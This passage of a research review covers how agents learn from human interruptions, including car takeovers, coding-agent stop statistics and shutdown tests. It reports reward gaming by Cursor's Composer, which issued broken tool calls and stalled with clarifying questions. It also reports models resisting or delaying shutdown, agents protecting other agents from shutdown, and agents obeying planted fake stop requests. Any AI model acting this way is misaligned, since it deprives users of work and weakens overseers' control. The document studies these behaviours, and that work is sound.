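| +1.2 s | The average time to collision is at its lowest, in takeovers with braking |
| +2.1 s | The car has stopped closing in or regained its earlier margin (median) |

Time to collision is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 78.5 per cent of 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system disengaged than in the five seconds before. A learner that scored the car and the driver by the safety margin while each had control would often attribute to the driver a danger that began under the car's control.

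If the car chooses ten actions a second, a method that penalizes only the last action before the takeover penalizes the one at −0.1 seconds. The car may have started to brake by then, so the method would penalize the right action for coming too late. ReF-HIL, which lowers the value of up to ten actions before a takeover, would cover only the last second and miss the start of the failure. A three-second window would include the whole failure, but also a second and a half of faultless driving.

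Schwager and colleagues let the length of the window depend on the length of the takeover. Their controller stretches each pedal intervention backwards along the road:

new position = d − α × (d_end − d)

Here d is a position at which the driver had control, d_end is where the intervention ended, and α is 0.5. The start of the intervention moves back by half its length, but never by more than three seconds of driving. At a steady speed, a two-second intervention would start one second earlier, and any intervention of six seconds or more would start three seconds earlier. The researchers chose α by examining recordings from earlier studies, and they reduce the extension near sharp curves for safety. The rule is practical, but how long a driver stays on the pedal depends largely on the road ahead and may have little to do with how quickly the driver noticed the problem.

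In Spencer and colleagues' method, the blamed period also starts shortly before the takeover, but it lasts until shortly before the person hands back control. This makes sense if the person spends most of the takeover getting the agent out of a place where it should never have been.

Reinforcement learning passes a penalty back to the action that made the stop unavoidable, so in principle it could find the failure to brake without a fixed window. This works only if the car's record of the situation contains enough information, and a driver who has already decided to intervene may look exactly like one who hasn't. In Pronovost and colleagues' simulations, RLIF almost always failed when stops came late enough.

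Reaction times also vary too much for one window to suit every case. Wang and Zhou cite research in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after a non-urgent request. When progress stalls, there may be no single step to blame. A driver who takes over because they expect the car to fail is objecting to an action the car never took.

### What this means for the five views

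The view that a stop is a choice explains takeovers during stalled progress well, at least in Jeon and colleagues' version, which compares whole courses of events. If the arm would only keep nudging the cup, taking over is the better option even though no single nudge was a mistake. Takeovers for planned manoeuvres are harder to explain. A driver who takes over to turn left prefers turning to going straight on, but a learner that evaluates only how well the car keeps its lane will infer that the driver disliked the car's lane keeping.

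Treating every takeover as a penalty could teach the same car to avoid junctions. But penalizing takeovers that follow stalled progress would also discourage it from staying parked, which is what Huang and colleagues' car did.

The results favour methods of learning from corrections that test a correction or infer an intention from it over methods that copy it. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, a robot that copied every correction would often have replaced its own action with a worse one.

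Ignoring a takeover is right when the press was accidental or the driver just wants to turn, but ignoring all takeovers would discard the preferences behind more than half of the interventions in Porsche's road study. Designers may not have to treat all takeovers alike, since Schwager and colleagues report that neural networks can distinguish takeovers that drivers have to make because of the system's limits from those they choose to make.

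An agent that defers to people needs to determine whether a person was right to step in, and a clumsy correction doesn't show that they were wrong. An operator who takes three times as many steps as necessary may still have been right that the robot arm was stuck. A driver who wants to go faster round a bend is the authority on that preference, but not on whether the speed is safe. Takeovers prompted by danger are the hardest to judge because, as Wang and Zhou acknowledge, their recordings can't show what would have happened if the system had stayed on.

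## Why people interrupt software agents

Programmers who stop a coding agent often type the reason in their next message, while drivers who take over from an automated car rarely explain why. Software agents also log most of what they do, so researchers can study stops on a much larger scale than with robots or cars.

The largest dataset comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studied how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. It includes a sample of 500,000 interruptions, in which a user stopped the agent while it was still responding to their last message. Claude, the language model that runs the agent, read each interruption and the surrounding session, inferred a reason, and grouped similar reasons. Anthropic's researchers then merged some groups and edited the group names.

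| Reason for interrupting | Share | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | The agent made a mistake or lacked information |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | More work of this kind costs more than it is worth |
| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% | No fault, but the rest of the run had lost its value |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% | No fault, but the user prefers to do that step |
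| The requirements changed | 5% | No fault so far, but the goal is now different |

The list is not exhaustive, and the other 32 per cent of interruptions don't appear in it.

The largest group is the hardest to interpret because it combines two situations. Suppose a programmer stops an agent that is running tests against the live database. If the project's instructions named a test database, the agent made a mistake, and the choice deserves a low score. If nobody had mentioned a test database, the agent may have chosen sensibly given the information it had. In that case it needs the missing fact, and a low score would wrongly teach it to avoid running tests.

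Stops in the second group resemble cases where a person takes over a robot arm after its progress stalls. They suggest that the reward function should penalize the use of time and money, though a command can also hang because a server is down.

When a user stops an agent because they have enough help, halting is better than continuing. A learner that treats the stop as a choice between the two gets this case right if it scores only the remaining work. A learner that treats the stop as a penalty does worse, because it penalizes the steps just before the stop. Those steps may have given the user the answer, so the penalty could teach the agent to delay being useful. The users who wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code, had a preference about who did it, even though the agent might have done it perfectly well.

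At least 19 per cent of the interruptions therefore imply no fault. Like an operator stopping the arm at the end of a shift, these interruptions weaken the evidence from all the others unless the learner can tell which are which.

The classification is open to doubt. Anthropic checked it against internal data where possible, but its researchers couldn't inspect the underlying sessions because of privacy constraints. Claude was also explaining why people interrupted its own work. The label "missing context" suggests that the user left something out, but the published figures don't show how often the agent could have found the context itself.

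Developers emphasise agents' faults more when they describe their own habits. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Sixty-five per cent said they intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54 per cent because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51 per cent because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. These are shares of developers rather than of interruptions, so they don't contradict Anthropic's figures. People may also remember the runs that went wrong and forget the ones they cut short because they already had what they needed.

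### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic found that users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. Experienced users also let the agent run without any manual approval more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

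People who trust an agent more also stop it more often, probably because they supervise it differently. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. A new user could refuse a bad command before it ran, whereas an experienced user let commands run and interrupted when something went wrong. The same objection would therefore count as a refusal from the new user and an interruption from the experienced one. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks or notice trouble sooner.

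Experienced users' turns are probably longer as well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that a prompt from a novice set off about five actions by the agent, and a prompt from an expert about 12. If all the new users were novices and all the experienced ones were experts, new users would interrupt once every 100 actions and experienced users once every 133, so experienced users would interrupt more per turn but less per action. This is only an illustration, because one study measured experience by the number of sessions and the other by how much the user seemed to know about the task.

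An interruption rate also doesn't count people who give up. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Someone who closes the window in frustration may be more dissatisfied than someone who interrupts and tries again.

A lack of refusals does not show that people approve of what an agent does. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably for harmless commands, but an experiment suggests that people also approve dangerous ones. Each of 1,053 paid testers did a coding task in which one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to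 about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual. Even so, an agent that treated these approvals as the choices of attentive people would learn that dangerous commands are acceptable.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. That check became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026, so the link between experience and automatic approval describes an older version of the product. If new users no longer approve each action, they may interrupt more often even if the agent is as good as before.

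The rate also depends on who is using the agent. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained about 28 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2 per cent.

An intervention rate is more informative alongside a separate measure of success. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Comparing agents on the same tasks also helps. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that does this with a simulated user supervising each agent, found that agents needing more corrections performed much worse. But the simulated user can object only between turns, so this result doesn't cover interruptions.

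### Interruptions and later objections

Users object far more often after the agent has finished its turn than during it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs alongside their code. The September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns and pushed back after 45.7 per cent. In the first release, from April, the figures were 5 and 41 per cent.

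Only interruptions stop the agent mid-turn. Later objections, which are corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work, come after the agent has finished its turn. They outnumber interruptions by ten to one, so a study that pools the two mostly measures dissatisfaction with results.

The figure for later objections is also rough. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels for whether a message was pushback matched human labels in 79 of 100 test cases. Its instructions were to lean towards pushback in uncertain cases if the message contained words such as "wrong" or "undo".

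A stricter count in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives much lower numbers. It covers 20,574 sessions, including those in the first release of SWE-chat, and includes a breakdown between developer and agent only if the developer objected and the conversation supported the complaint. A second check by a language model rejected almost half of the candidates, leaving about 5 breakdowns per 100 user turns in command-line sessions and 13 in code editors. Part of the gap arises because one breakdown can lead to several objections. Some of the pushback in SWE-chat may also be developers refining the work as they normally would.

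Tang and colleagues attributed 36 per cent of the breakdowns to the agent's failure to follow a clear instruction and 15 per cent to a vague or incomplete instruction. In 27 per cent of cases, the cause couldn't be inferred even from a log of the whole conversation, and a learner given only the stop would have much less information.

Claude Code leaves its planning mode by presenting a plan and asking to begin. This step makes up only 0.1 per cent of the agent's tool calls, but Baumann and colleagues found that it was the last call in 14.7 per cent of interrupted turns. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans they are shown. Stops at this point are unusually good evidence of what people want, because users have just seen what the agent plans to do.

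SWE-chat probably misses many of the most decisive stops, because a session log never reaches the public repository if the developer abandons everything the agent did. The developers are also early adopters who work in public, and about 16 per cent of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

### Sharing a browser with an agent

People who supervise a web-browsing agent can click and type on the same page, so they can take over as well as interrupt. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to complete 20 tasks each with an agent they could pause or override at any step. Ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for up to $2,000, were the same for everyone, and participants chose the other ten. The 400 sessions form a dataset called CowCorpus.

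Participants intervened when the agent clicked the wrong thing or got stuck in a loop, when its choices didn't match their preferences, and when a page was too difficult for it. A person who solves a captcha for the agent, for example, reveals little beyond wanting the task done.

Guo and colleagues then measured how often each person intervened, how many steps they took themselves, how late in the task they did so, and how often they gave control back. A clustering algorithm set to find four groups produced these:

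| Pattern | Interventions | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rare | The agent completes most tasks alone |
| Hands-on | Frequent and fairly late | Control often passes back and forth |
| Collaborative | Selective and earlier | The person consistently gives control back |
| Takeover | Infrequent and usually late | The person tends to finish the task |

With only 20 participants, the boundaries between the groups are uncertain, but the differences matter for learning what users prefer. Silence from a hands-off user is weak evidence of approval, and a late stop by someone in the takeover group may just mean they would rather do the last step themselves.

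Predicting individual interventions proved difficult. The best model, Gemma 27B trained on CowCorpus, predicted correctly at 85.3 per cent of steps. A program that always predicted no intervention would also score 85.3 per cent, because people intervened in only about one step in seven. Guo and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 61.4 percentage points, but Gemma without that training was right only 23.9 per cent of the time.

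A fairer measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted interventions that happened with the share of actual interventions that the model predicted. The trained model scored 0.30, while a program that predicted an intervention at every step would score 0.26. The model had therefore learned only a little about when people step in.

Guo and colleagues nevertheless built an agent that asked for help only when such a model predicted that the user would intervene. Sixteen people tried it, and their ratings averaged 36.8 per cent higher than earlier ratings of an agent without the model. Only four of the 16 had used the earlier agent, so the comparison is largely between different people. The new agent also asked for confirmation less often, which users might have liked even if the model's predictions were poor.

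### Revealed preferences and changed ones

SWE-chat's labelling guide lists "on second thought, skip the tests" as one example of a correction. A coding agent might receive this message after spending 20 steps writing tests.

The programmer may never have wanted tests for a throwaway script. If so, the stop reveals a preference they had all along. The 20 steps were wasted, and the agent should skip the tests next time it writes such a script. Or the programmer may have wanted tests until a customer moved a demonstration up to this afternoon. In that case, the preference changed during the task. The 20 steps were right when the agent took them, and the next script should have tests unless there is another deadline.

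The agent should stop writing tests whether or not the programmer's preference changed during the run, so the difference matters mainly for what the agent learns. Methods that infer a reward function from stops generally assume that one function, r, applies to the whole run. If the preference changed, there are two, r₁ before the change and r₂ after it, and the stop is evidence about r₂. A learner that assumes a single function will conclude that this programmer dislikes tests. A learner that treats the stop as a penalty may also penalize earlier steps that were correct under r₁.

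Some preferences fall between these two cases. In CowCorpus, people who asked the agent to buy toothpaste often didn't mention a brand until they saw the agent choosing a different one. They may have had a favourite all along, or formed a preference only when they saw the options. Either way, the agent could have learned which brand they wanted only by asking.

Most stops seem to reveal existing preferences rather than changes in them. In Anthropic's data, 5 per cent of interruptions came from changed requirements and 32 per cent supplied context or corrections, so about one in seven of the stops in these two groups reflected a change. Baumann and colleagues classified users as mind changers in 4.6 per cent of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8 per cent of the others. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects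 how the agent pursues it. In one session, a user asked for an update to a README file, the agent started running installation commands, and the user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word. All of these classifications rely on a language model's reading of the conversation, however, and users don't always say when they change their minds.

Despite its title, *When Users Change Their Mind* mostly tests whether agents can use information that arrives late. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, starts with 165 web tasks with known answers. A language model rewrote each request so that it lacked a detail, contained an error or included an unnecessary condition, then wrote a follow-up message to fix the problem. The agent gets the altered request first and the message later, by default after 60 per cent of the steps it took in a run without the message. Together, the two always mean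 the same as the original request, so the simulated user's goal never changes.

The table gives success rates for the strongest and weakest of the six models tested, with and without the message:

| What the message does | Claude Opus 4.5 without | Claude Opus 4.5 with | Mistral Large 3 without | Mistral Large 3 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a missing detail | 13% | 55% | 8% | 22% |
| Corrects an error | 2% | 54% | 2% | 18% |
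| Removes a condition | 30% | 52% | 13% | 19% |

Both models used the message, but even the stronger one failed nearly half the time. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message. In one failure, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user asked it to start from a different place. The agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong journey. The six models date from 2025, so current agents may do better.

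These figures don't show how much the late information hurt the agents' performance, because the agents never attempted the tasks with the full request from the start. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) makes that comparison for programming. A simulated developer gives the agent incomplete instructions, then reveals the remaining requirements while reviewing its work. The strongest models succeeded about half as often this way as when they received the same tasks in full.

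Neither benchmark tests how an agent decides what to do with work that was right under the old goal, which is the hardest part of handling a real change of mind. InterruptBench excludes such cases by design, because its messages never invalidate the agent's earlier progress.

Replaying a session with a different agent could help separate objections to the agent's behaviour from changes in what the user wants. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) uses a recorded session to model each outcome the user wanted, the standards it had to meet, and what led the user to raise or drop it. For example, a user might ask for a test only once a feature works, or give up on an approach after learning a new fact. A simulated user then follows this model while working with a new agent. If the real user objected only because the first agent saved its changes too early, the simulated user should not object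 to an agent that waits.

Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with a simulated user and two agents, one told to avoid whatever the real user had objected to and the other told to repeat it. They scored each replay on how much of the work the agent completed and how many messages the simulated user had to send. The agent that avoided the objections did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23, and the rest were tied. With three other kinds of simulated user, the difference between the agents was small enough to be due to chance.

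The method is still unreliable, because in about half of the replays the simulated user asked for extra work that the real user had never requested. It also depends on finding the reason for a change in the session. If the programmer never mentioned that the demonstration had moved, the model could not determine why the tests were no longer wanted.

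## Whether training on stops teaches agents to evade them

Some developers now retrain coding agents on users' reactions. This might teach an agent to correct its faults, but it might also teach it to resist being stopped or to evade objections, as Pronovost and colleagues' lander and the parked car evaded stops. The closest case in a deployed product is Composer, the coding model in the Cursor code editor.

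### Retraining Composer on users' reactions

Coding models learn mostly in simulated projects. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person supervising the agent. Cursor therefore also trains its Composer model on what real users do. Its engineers release a version of the model, convert users' responses into rewards, adjust the model and test the result. If it hasn't become noticeably worse, they release it and start again. A cycle takes about five hours, so each version learns almost entirely from reactions to its own work.

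The engineers tested the effect of retraining on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. The retrained agent's edits persisted in the code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and latency fell by 10.3 per cent. If these are relative changes, the first two are small. For example, a relative fall of 3.13 per cent would lower SWE-chat's pushback rate only from 45.7 to 44.3 per cent. Still, the changes suggest the model learned to do less of what users objected to.

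Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the formatted requests it uses to read files and run commands. The engineers originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the negative reward.

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer would succeed at a task 30 per cent of the time. An honest attempt then scores −0.4 on average, while an attempt discarded for a broken call scores 0. Discarding an example can't directly reinforce the broken call, so training probably made broken calls more likely indirectly. Each recorded failure makes the valid calls that led to it less likely, and since the probabilities of all possible calls add up to 1, broken calls become more likely. The engineers fixed this by counting broken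 calls as negative examples. Deleting every interrupted run would create a similar loophole, because an agent about to fail could avoid the penalty by getting itself interrupted.

In the second failure, which was harder to spot, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. For example, if an edit earned 1 point when the user kept it and lost 1 when the user rejected it, while a question scored 0, asking would beat any edit that was more likely than not to be rejected, even if the request was clear and the work was merely difficult.

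The engineers noticed the problem because they were tracking how often Composer edited code, and that rate was falling steeply. They changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. Complaints alone might not have revealed the problem, because users who receive no code can't report bad code. The share of edits that persist could have risen, since the remaining edits would have been the safe ones. The improvements in Composer 1.5 are therefore convincing only if its editing rate did not fall.

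Both failures are evasion rather than resistance, because users could still stop the agent at any time. But a clarifying question can also be what a person wants, much like deferring in the off-switch game. To tell deference from evasion, an engineer has to know whether the user's answer could have changed what the agent should do.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get work done and each exploit becomes a bug report. This is persuasive for exploits that annoy people, but less so for the broken tool calls, because even if one annoyed a user, it would still have been missing from the training data.

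Composer's case also involves more than interruptions, because users can object after the agent has finished by deleting code or writing a dissatisfied message. If they do so as often as the users in SWE-chat, stops make up only a small part of the signal. Jackson and colleagues don't report separate results for stops, so the case supports a conclusion about them only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because an agent can reduce both stops and complaints by attempting less. It may also become closer, since Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours in the background, with less frequent but clearer feedback, and longer runs give people more opportunities to stop them.

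### Shutdown tests and the wording of instructions

Measuring resistance requires a different kind of test, in which the agent can avoid complying. Researchers usually give an already trained language model a task and tell it to shut down before the task is done.

In the best-known test, by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad's account of the 2026 version, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

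Explicit instructions greatly reduced shutdown resistance. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the prompt said shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the current task, and to 2 per cent only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over all other instructions.

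Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran a similar test in 2025, described in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They worked mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter standard, under which anything other than immediate compliance was a failure. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs:

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
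| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request arrives after the task is finished | 100% |

The two versions with clear precedence also told the model which action counted as complying. With those versions, o3 and o4-mini too complied in all 500 runs.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that Gemini had received two conflicting instructions and couldn't tell which mattered more. When it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89 per cent of these failures, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. They see a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions, not evidence that the model was pursuing its own aim.

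Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. Palisade's clarified instructions had not removed the behaviour completely, and they worked less well than the new wording when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried them. Whatever the cause, an agent is hard to rely on if its willingness to stop depends on such details of wording.

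In a June 2026 critique, Thorstad disputes some writers' use of these tests as evidence that future systems would resist shutdown even when about to cause an existential catastrophe. He says that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which resistance did no significant harm. He adds that Grok 4 accounted for most of the remaining problem, and that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test. He finds the high initial rates unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

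This answers the argument about catastrophe well but is less reassuring about everyday stops. People who cancel a run have usually not told the agent beforehand that cancelling takes priority over everything else. The resistance three models showed without such an instruction therefore matters for ordinary use, even though it largely disappeared in two of them once the instruction was added.

### Tests on newer models

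The more recent *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) answers the complaint about a single task. It inserts a stop request into a recorded coding session and asks a model to continue from there. The sessions came from 50 tasks in each of two programming benchmarks and 50 real sessions in SWE-chat. Seven models were tested with six kinds of request at ten points in each session, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator.

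Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The signature check mattered a great deal. Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without it, and planted 32 fake stop requests per model in data that the agent read during its work. On Terminal-Bench 2, the results were as follows:

| Model | Ignored or refused genuine stops, with signature check | Same, without signature check | Obeyed fake stops |
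|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, ignored nearly a quarter of unsigned stop requests. In the tests with a signature check, it obeyed every genuine request and only one fake. Much of its apparent resistance was probably caution about who was asking, which is desirable in an agent that reads files written by strangers. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed almost all genuine stop requests, but a stranger could have stopped it just as easily.

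Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure. In 60.8 per cent of the SWE-chat failures, or roughly 0.9 per cent of all SWE-chat tests, the agent had already confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents said that the task took priority or was nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was ordered to stop and warned that its budget was running out, it treated the warning as a reason to hurry.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates, but it measures something broader. In its 142 scenarios, a simulated person hands an agent a decision that affects the agent itself, such as accepting shutdown, giving up access to a system or reporting its own mistake. The paper counts as self-preservation any behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, and includes cases where the agent protests but then complies.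 Across 15 models, self-preservation occurred in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes, ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70 per cent of those episodes, the person did not get the outcome they needed.

Shutdown ranked near the middle of the nine types of decision, while giving up access or computing power had the highest rate, at 69 per cent. Claude Haiku 5.5 had an overall rate of 61 per cent, but in 43 per cent of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had delegated the decision, though they concede that deferring can be reasonable. Composer's questions are ambiguous in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same developer as Haiku, had one of the lowest rates.

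In October 2026, the press also reported a figure of 38 per cent from a study by the Stuttgart researcher Thilo Hagendorff and his team. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) describes agents sabotaging their own shutdown. However, AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), relaying a report in the German newspaper Bild, says that the agents were supposed to supervise another system and switch it off if necessary, but tried to prevent its shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases.

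If the second description is right, the figure belongs with findings on what researchers in California call "peer preservation", the tendency of models to protect other models from shutdown, and isn't a rate of resistance to being stopped. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reported on this tendency in April. An agent that had learned to avoid stops because they reduced its reward would have no obvious reason to protect a different agent.

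### What causes the resistance

Developers reward agents for finishing tasks, and an agent that has learned to finish may keep working after a stop request even if nobody stopped it in training. Alternatively, training may have included stops that reduced the agent's reward, and the theory of on-policy learners predicts that such an agent will learn to avoid them. The behaviour could also come from unrelated data, such as stories about machines that don't want to die. All three causes could produce the same behaviour in a shutdown test.

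In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's last condition, the models complied once the task was finished, which looks like evidence that unfinished work is the cause. The result counts against a general aversion to shutdown and against a learned penalty of the kind RLIF uses, where the agent loses a point whenever it is stopped. But it doesn't rule out training on stops. If the agent lost only the reward it would have earned by continuing, it would lose nothing when stopped after finishing the task, and so would have no reason to avoid that stop.

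Biyani and colleagues compared six kinds of request, and models complied most often when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the work. On SWE-chat, they failed to comply with 0.3 per cent of these messages, compared with 2.7 per cent of plain orders to stop. This fits the idea that models resist stopping in order to complete the task, because a cancelled task no longer needs completing. But they failed to comply with only 0.4 per cent of orders citing an emergency halt by a human overseer, even though these orders did not cancel the task, so authority or urgency may work nearly as well.

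Unfinished work can't be the whole explanation in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios. They changed one condition at a time and recorded the reasons that agents gave. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, it cited its own fate in 3 per cent of episodes, down from 10 per cent, and still cited the task in 12 per cent. When the work was safe without the agent, the cases citing the task roughly halved and the others didn't change.

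Stated reasons may not be the real ones, so Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that asked for the same decision but changed who would bear its cost:

| Decision | Self-preservation in the first version | Self-preservation in the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a knowledge test | 24% if a high score means the agent's deletion | 5% if the score changes nothing |
| Labelling data for a monitoring tool | 21% if the tool will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or a person |
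| Deleting the agent's memory | 54% if it holds a clinic's only copy of some notes | 10% if it holds no such notes |
| Choosing what to cut to save money | 51% if the rule removes the agent | 64% if it removes an ordinary tool |

The first two pairs suggest that agents sometimes protect themselves. The third shows that concern for other people can look like self-preservation. In the fourth, the difference could be due to chance, but agents clearly resisted the cut even without a threat to themselves.

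These results seem to conflict with those of Rajamanoharan and Nanda, whose models complied every time, even when told that a newer model would replace them. This may be because their models were clearly instructed to put shutdown first, while Zhang and colleagues' simulated person left the decision to the agent. A weak preference for continuing could show up only when the agent is allowed to decide.

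A commenter on Google DeepMind's post raised the related objection that an instruction can suppress resistance without removing the reasoning behind it, because models follow explicit instructions closely. The commenter expects that reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. One of the investigators replied that a model that resists shutdown because it would prevent the current task is different from one that has learned in training to preserve itself whatever it is doing. On this view, the maths test provides evidence only of the first.

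Comparing finished models can't test the commenter's prediction, which is about training. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 presumably had a lot of training on long tasks, and both had low rates of evasion in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios. But their developers may also have trained them to accept being stopped, which would hide any evasion they had learned from the long tasks.

### Studies that vary the training

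In small simulations, researchers can conclude that stopping an agent taught it to avoid stops, because an agent such as Leike and colleagues' on-policy agent has no other reason to disable an interruption. That conclusion is much harder to draw about language models because they go through so many kinds of training.

According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this kind of training, people judge a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they would favour. The finding is evidence that training on human judgements can affect what a model says about shutdown. But the people were judging answers, not stopping an agent, and a model's stated preference may not predict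 what it does with tools.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) varied the training data on a much larger scale in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They searched automatically for small datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers, that look like ordinary training material but unexpectedly change a model's behaviour in some other area. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on one dataset at a time and tested it for one of eight behaviours, including resistance to shutdown. The search found 6,575 datasets that changed the tested behaviour, and 72 per cent of them had the same effect on all five other models they tried.

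Ye and colleagues picked 64 of these datasets, eight for each behaviour, for a study with human judges. About two-thirds of the 64 made the model more resistant to shutdown, although only eight had come from a search for that effect. The researchers suspect that the original model often answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and that almost any further training made it more willing to engage with them. If so, many of the datasets had little effect beyond that.

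Ye and colleagues' results don't show whether stops cause resistance, because they didn't compare data from stopped runs with data from completed tasks. In their test, the model has no tools or work in progress and gives a single written answer, which counts as resistance if it argues against a shutdown or appeals to the user's guilt. Their results do show that an experiment on stops needs a comparison group with an equal amount of unrelated training. Without one, a researcher who trained a model on interrupted runs and then found more resistance could blame the interruptions for an effect that any training would have had.

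### A comparison that would separate the causes

A suitable experiment would start with five copies of one model. The first would get no further training, and the second would train on unrelated text. The third would earn rewards for finishing coding tasks that nobody interrupts. The fourth would lose a point for each stop but earn nothing for finishing. The fifth would earn rewards for finishing, but people would stop some of its runs, and it would lose only the reward it would have earned later. All but the first would get the same amount of training.

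The researchers would then send every copy genuine stop requests during new tasks. The invented percentages below are rates of non-compliance, and each column shows the pattern that one explanation predicts:

| Training | Rewards for finishing cause resistance | Penalties for stops cause it | Lost task reward causes it | Any further training causes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
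| Unrelated text | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Task reward, no stops | 4% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
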